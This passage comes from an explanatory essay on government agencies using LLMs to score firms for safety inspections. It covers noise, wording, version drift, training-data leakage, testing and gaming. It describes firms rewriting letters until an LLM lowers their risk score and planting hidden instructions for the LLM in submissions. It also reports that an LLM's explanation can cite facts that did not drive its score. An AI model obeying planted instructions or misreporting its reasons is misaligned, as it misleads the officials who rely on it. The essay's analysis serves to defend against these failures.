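The firms swap places whenever the gap falls below zero. Zero is only 0.28 standard deviations below the average gap, so this happens in about 39% of runs.

Averaging several runs for each firm reduces the problem:

| Runs per firm | Standard deviation of the average score | Chance that the two firms swap places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 26% |
| 25 | 0.010 | 8% |
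| 100 | 0.005 | 0.2% |

For Harlow's agency, 25 runs for each of 4,000 firms would mean 100,000 runs a year. Averaging also can't remove an error that every run shares. If the LLM overrates firms with thick files, the average of 25 runs will overrate them too.

Swapping these two firms would lose the agency only 0.02 expected violations, but it would change which firm is inspected. Run-to-run noise doesn't favor any firm, so in one sense it resembles the lotteries that OSHA uses. However, OSHA knows the odds in its lottery and can show that it followed them, whereas an agency that scored each firm once doesn't know how close a firm came to missing the list. The agency could instead score each firm many times, list those clearly above the cutoff, and hold an open lottery among those whose scores are too close to separate.

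The wording of the instructions can also change which firms are inspected. "How likely is a severe violation?" and "How safe is this plant?" call for nearly the same judgment, but may lead an LLM to give different weight to, say, a worker's complaint. A new wording that raises every score by 0.05 leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that raises only the scores of firms with complaints can change it. An agency should therefore try several wordings before it starts scoring, keep the one it chooses, and record it as part of the rule. Turow reports that FDA officials see checking such instructions as part of quality assurance, and that they consider themselves at an early stage.

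Version changes are harder to control. The FDA went from Elsa 1.0 to Elsa 4.0 in 11 months. If an agency scored half its firms before an update and half afterward, and the new version gave scores 0.05 higher on average, firms in the second half would take inspection places from equally risky firms in the first. The agency would have to score every firm again. Anyone who wanted to check an old list would also need the old version, along with the saved files and instructions. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, nobody can rerun the list. Auditors had the same problem with the mine agency's overwritten database.

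### Facts from outside the file

Unlike a random forest, which uses only the variables analysts give it, an LLM also draws on whatever its training text contained about the firm, which can invalidate a back-test.

When an agency tests an LLM on past records, the LLM's training text may include what happened next. The Upper Big Branch mine exploded in April 2010, and the training text of a current LLM almost certainly includes accounts of the explosion. If an agency gave the LLM every mine's records as they stood at the end of 2009, and it ranked Upper Big Branch as the most dangerous, the agency couldn't tell whether the ranking came from a warning in the records or from those accounts. Smaller firms raise the same problem, because agencies publish inspection results and press releases that name the companies they fine.

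Telling the LLM to ignore later events doesn't guarantee that it will. The safe course is to test it on inspections that took place after its training data ended. A comparison with an ordinary model can then show how much an earlier back-test exaggerated. In this invented example, each model chooses its top firms from two years of inspections:

| | Hit rate on inspections before the LLM's training cut-off | Hit rate on inspections after it |
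|---|---|---|
| LLM | 60% | 42% |
| Ordinary model | 41% | 40% |

The ordinary model did about as well in both years, so the later firms weren't much harder to predict. The LLM's 18-point drop probably happened mostly because it had seen the earlier firms' outcomes in training.

Hiding the firm's name helps but may not be enough. A file about a large underground coal mine in West Virginia with a particular record of methane citations could still identify the mine. The tester can ask the LLM to guess which firm each file describes, then drop the files it guesses correctly.

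In everyday use, outside knowledge can help a model score firms, just as a news story about layoffs in a maintenance department can improve a good inspector's hunch. But news coverage is uneven, so a well-known company could score higher than an unknown one with the same record. The training text may also describe an owner who sold the plant years ago, or repeat a violation already in the file, so that it counts twice. If Harlow's manager thinks a mistake raised Harlow's score, nobody can look up what the training text contained or correct it.

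An agency can measure how much a firm's name affects its score by scoring each file with the name and without it. If firms that have been in the news average 0.40 with their names and 0.31 without, while other firms average 0.25 both ways, the names are raising the first group's scores. The agency can then use inspection results to decide whether the increase reflects real information.

### Reasons that may not be the cause

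Unlike a random forest, an LLM can write a paragraph explaining its score. But the explanation is also generated text, and the facts it cites may not be the ones that determined the score.

An agency can test an LLM's explanation of a score by editing the file and scoring it again. Suppose an LLM scores a plant at 0.62 and explains that a platform has no railing. The agency deletes the line about the railing and scores the file 25 times, and the average is 0.61. It restores that line, deletes one about a complaint from the union, and the average drops to 0.41. The complaint drove the score, and the LLM's explanation was wrong. The agency averages repeated runs because a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between single runs could be noise.

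A plausible but wrong explanation from a language model can do more damage than no explanation. GAO found that most of the IRS's AI tools for compliance and fraud give a score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to proceed. The IRS already hides the Line Anomaly Recommender's scores from the specialists who review the flagged returns. A well-written paragraph about suspicious deductions would probably sway them more than a score. An agency could have its reviewers form their own view of a file before they see the explanation.

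Musser also pointed out that an AI tool may count 100 papers that call a substance dangerous against three that don't, without judging the quality of any of them. In an inspection file, ten emails from one angry former employee could similarly outweigh a single report by an engineer who measured the fumes.

### Text that the firm wrote

When an LLM reads the file, a firm's score depends on how its documents are written as well as on its injury counts. The file may include Harlow's letter promising to fix the press guard, its safety manual and its answers to an inspector's questions. A consultant can make all of them sound better even if nobody fixes the guard.

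Companies already prepare documents expecting AI to read them. Turow reports that drug and device makers are building their own AI tools to check submissions before filing, and advises clients to do the same. FDA officials told companies to expect the agency to apply AI to what they submit. Much of this checking is useful, since a company that finds a missing test result before filing can run the test. With inspections, however, a firm can keep rewriting its letter until a similar LLM gives it a low risk score, then send that version. Gaming the score this way is easier than leaving injuries off a log, because every sentence in the letter can be true.

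An agency can test whether writing style affects its risk scores. It takes 100 letters from firms, has someone rewrite each one in smoother language with the same facts, and scores both versions. If the average score falls from 0.40 for the originals to 0.33 for the rewrites, polished style is lowering the scores. Using the LLM only to extract facts should be less vulnerable, because a question such as "Did the firm give a date for the repair?" has the same answer in both versions. The agency can also give more weight to text from inspectors, workers and customers than to the firm's own. Submitted documents can contain hidden instructions meant for the LLM, so the agency should treat everything a firm sends as evidence and never as instructions.

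### A test that could settle the question

A fair test would show whether an LLM finds violations that a simpler method misses. For an agency like Harlow's, it could run as follows:

1. The agency fixes the LLM's version, the instructions and the list of documents before the test begins, and saves copies.
2. It removes names, addresses and permit numbers from the files.
3. The LLM scores every firm at least 25 times, and the agency keeps all the scores.
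4. An ordinary model scores the same firms from the same records. A second ordinary model also gets the facts that the LLM extracted from the text.
5. Inspectors visit the top firms on each list and a random group from the whole population, without knowing why the agency chose each one. All visits take place after the LLM's training data ended.
6. The agency compares the hit rates of the lists, and compares the scores with the results in the random group to check calibration.

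The second ordinary model, which uses the extracted facts, shows whether any gain comes from the text or from the LLM's own judgment. If it does as well as direct scoring, the agency can use it because it is easier to check. The random group also includes firms that every method ranks low.

Such a test needs more inspections than it appears to. Suppose the LLM and the ordinary model each list 200 firms, and 120 firms are on both lists. The shared firms can't show which method is better, so the comparison depends on the 80 that only the LLM chose and the 80 that only the ordinary model chose. If inspectors find severe violations at 28 of the LLM's 80 firms (35%) and 20 of the ordinary model's 80 (25%), the gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the agency could not tell whether the LLM was better. Combining results from five years, or from five similar agencies,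 would shrink the margin to about ±6 points.

Five years is far longer than any version of Elsa has lasted. By the time an agency had proved that one version worked, it would probably be using another. This matters least when the language model only extracts information from reports and an ordinary model produces the scores. Staff can then check a new version in days by comparing its answers with a few hundred reports they have already read, and the scoring model stays the same. If the language model scores firms directly, testing each new version takes a new round of inspections.

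Agencies would also have to keep records of their tests, which they don't always do. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by the Treasury inspector general for tax on five uses of AI at the IRS. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but four of the five had no testing documents. The IRS agreed to set standard procedures and to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it had deployed. The FDA has built an automated system, REN Bench, to check LLM outputs against its own data, but Turow's account includes no results from it. Checking a risk score also differs from checking a summary against a document, because only an inspection can show whether the score was right.
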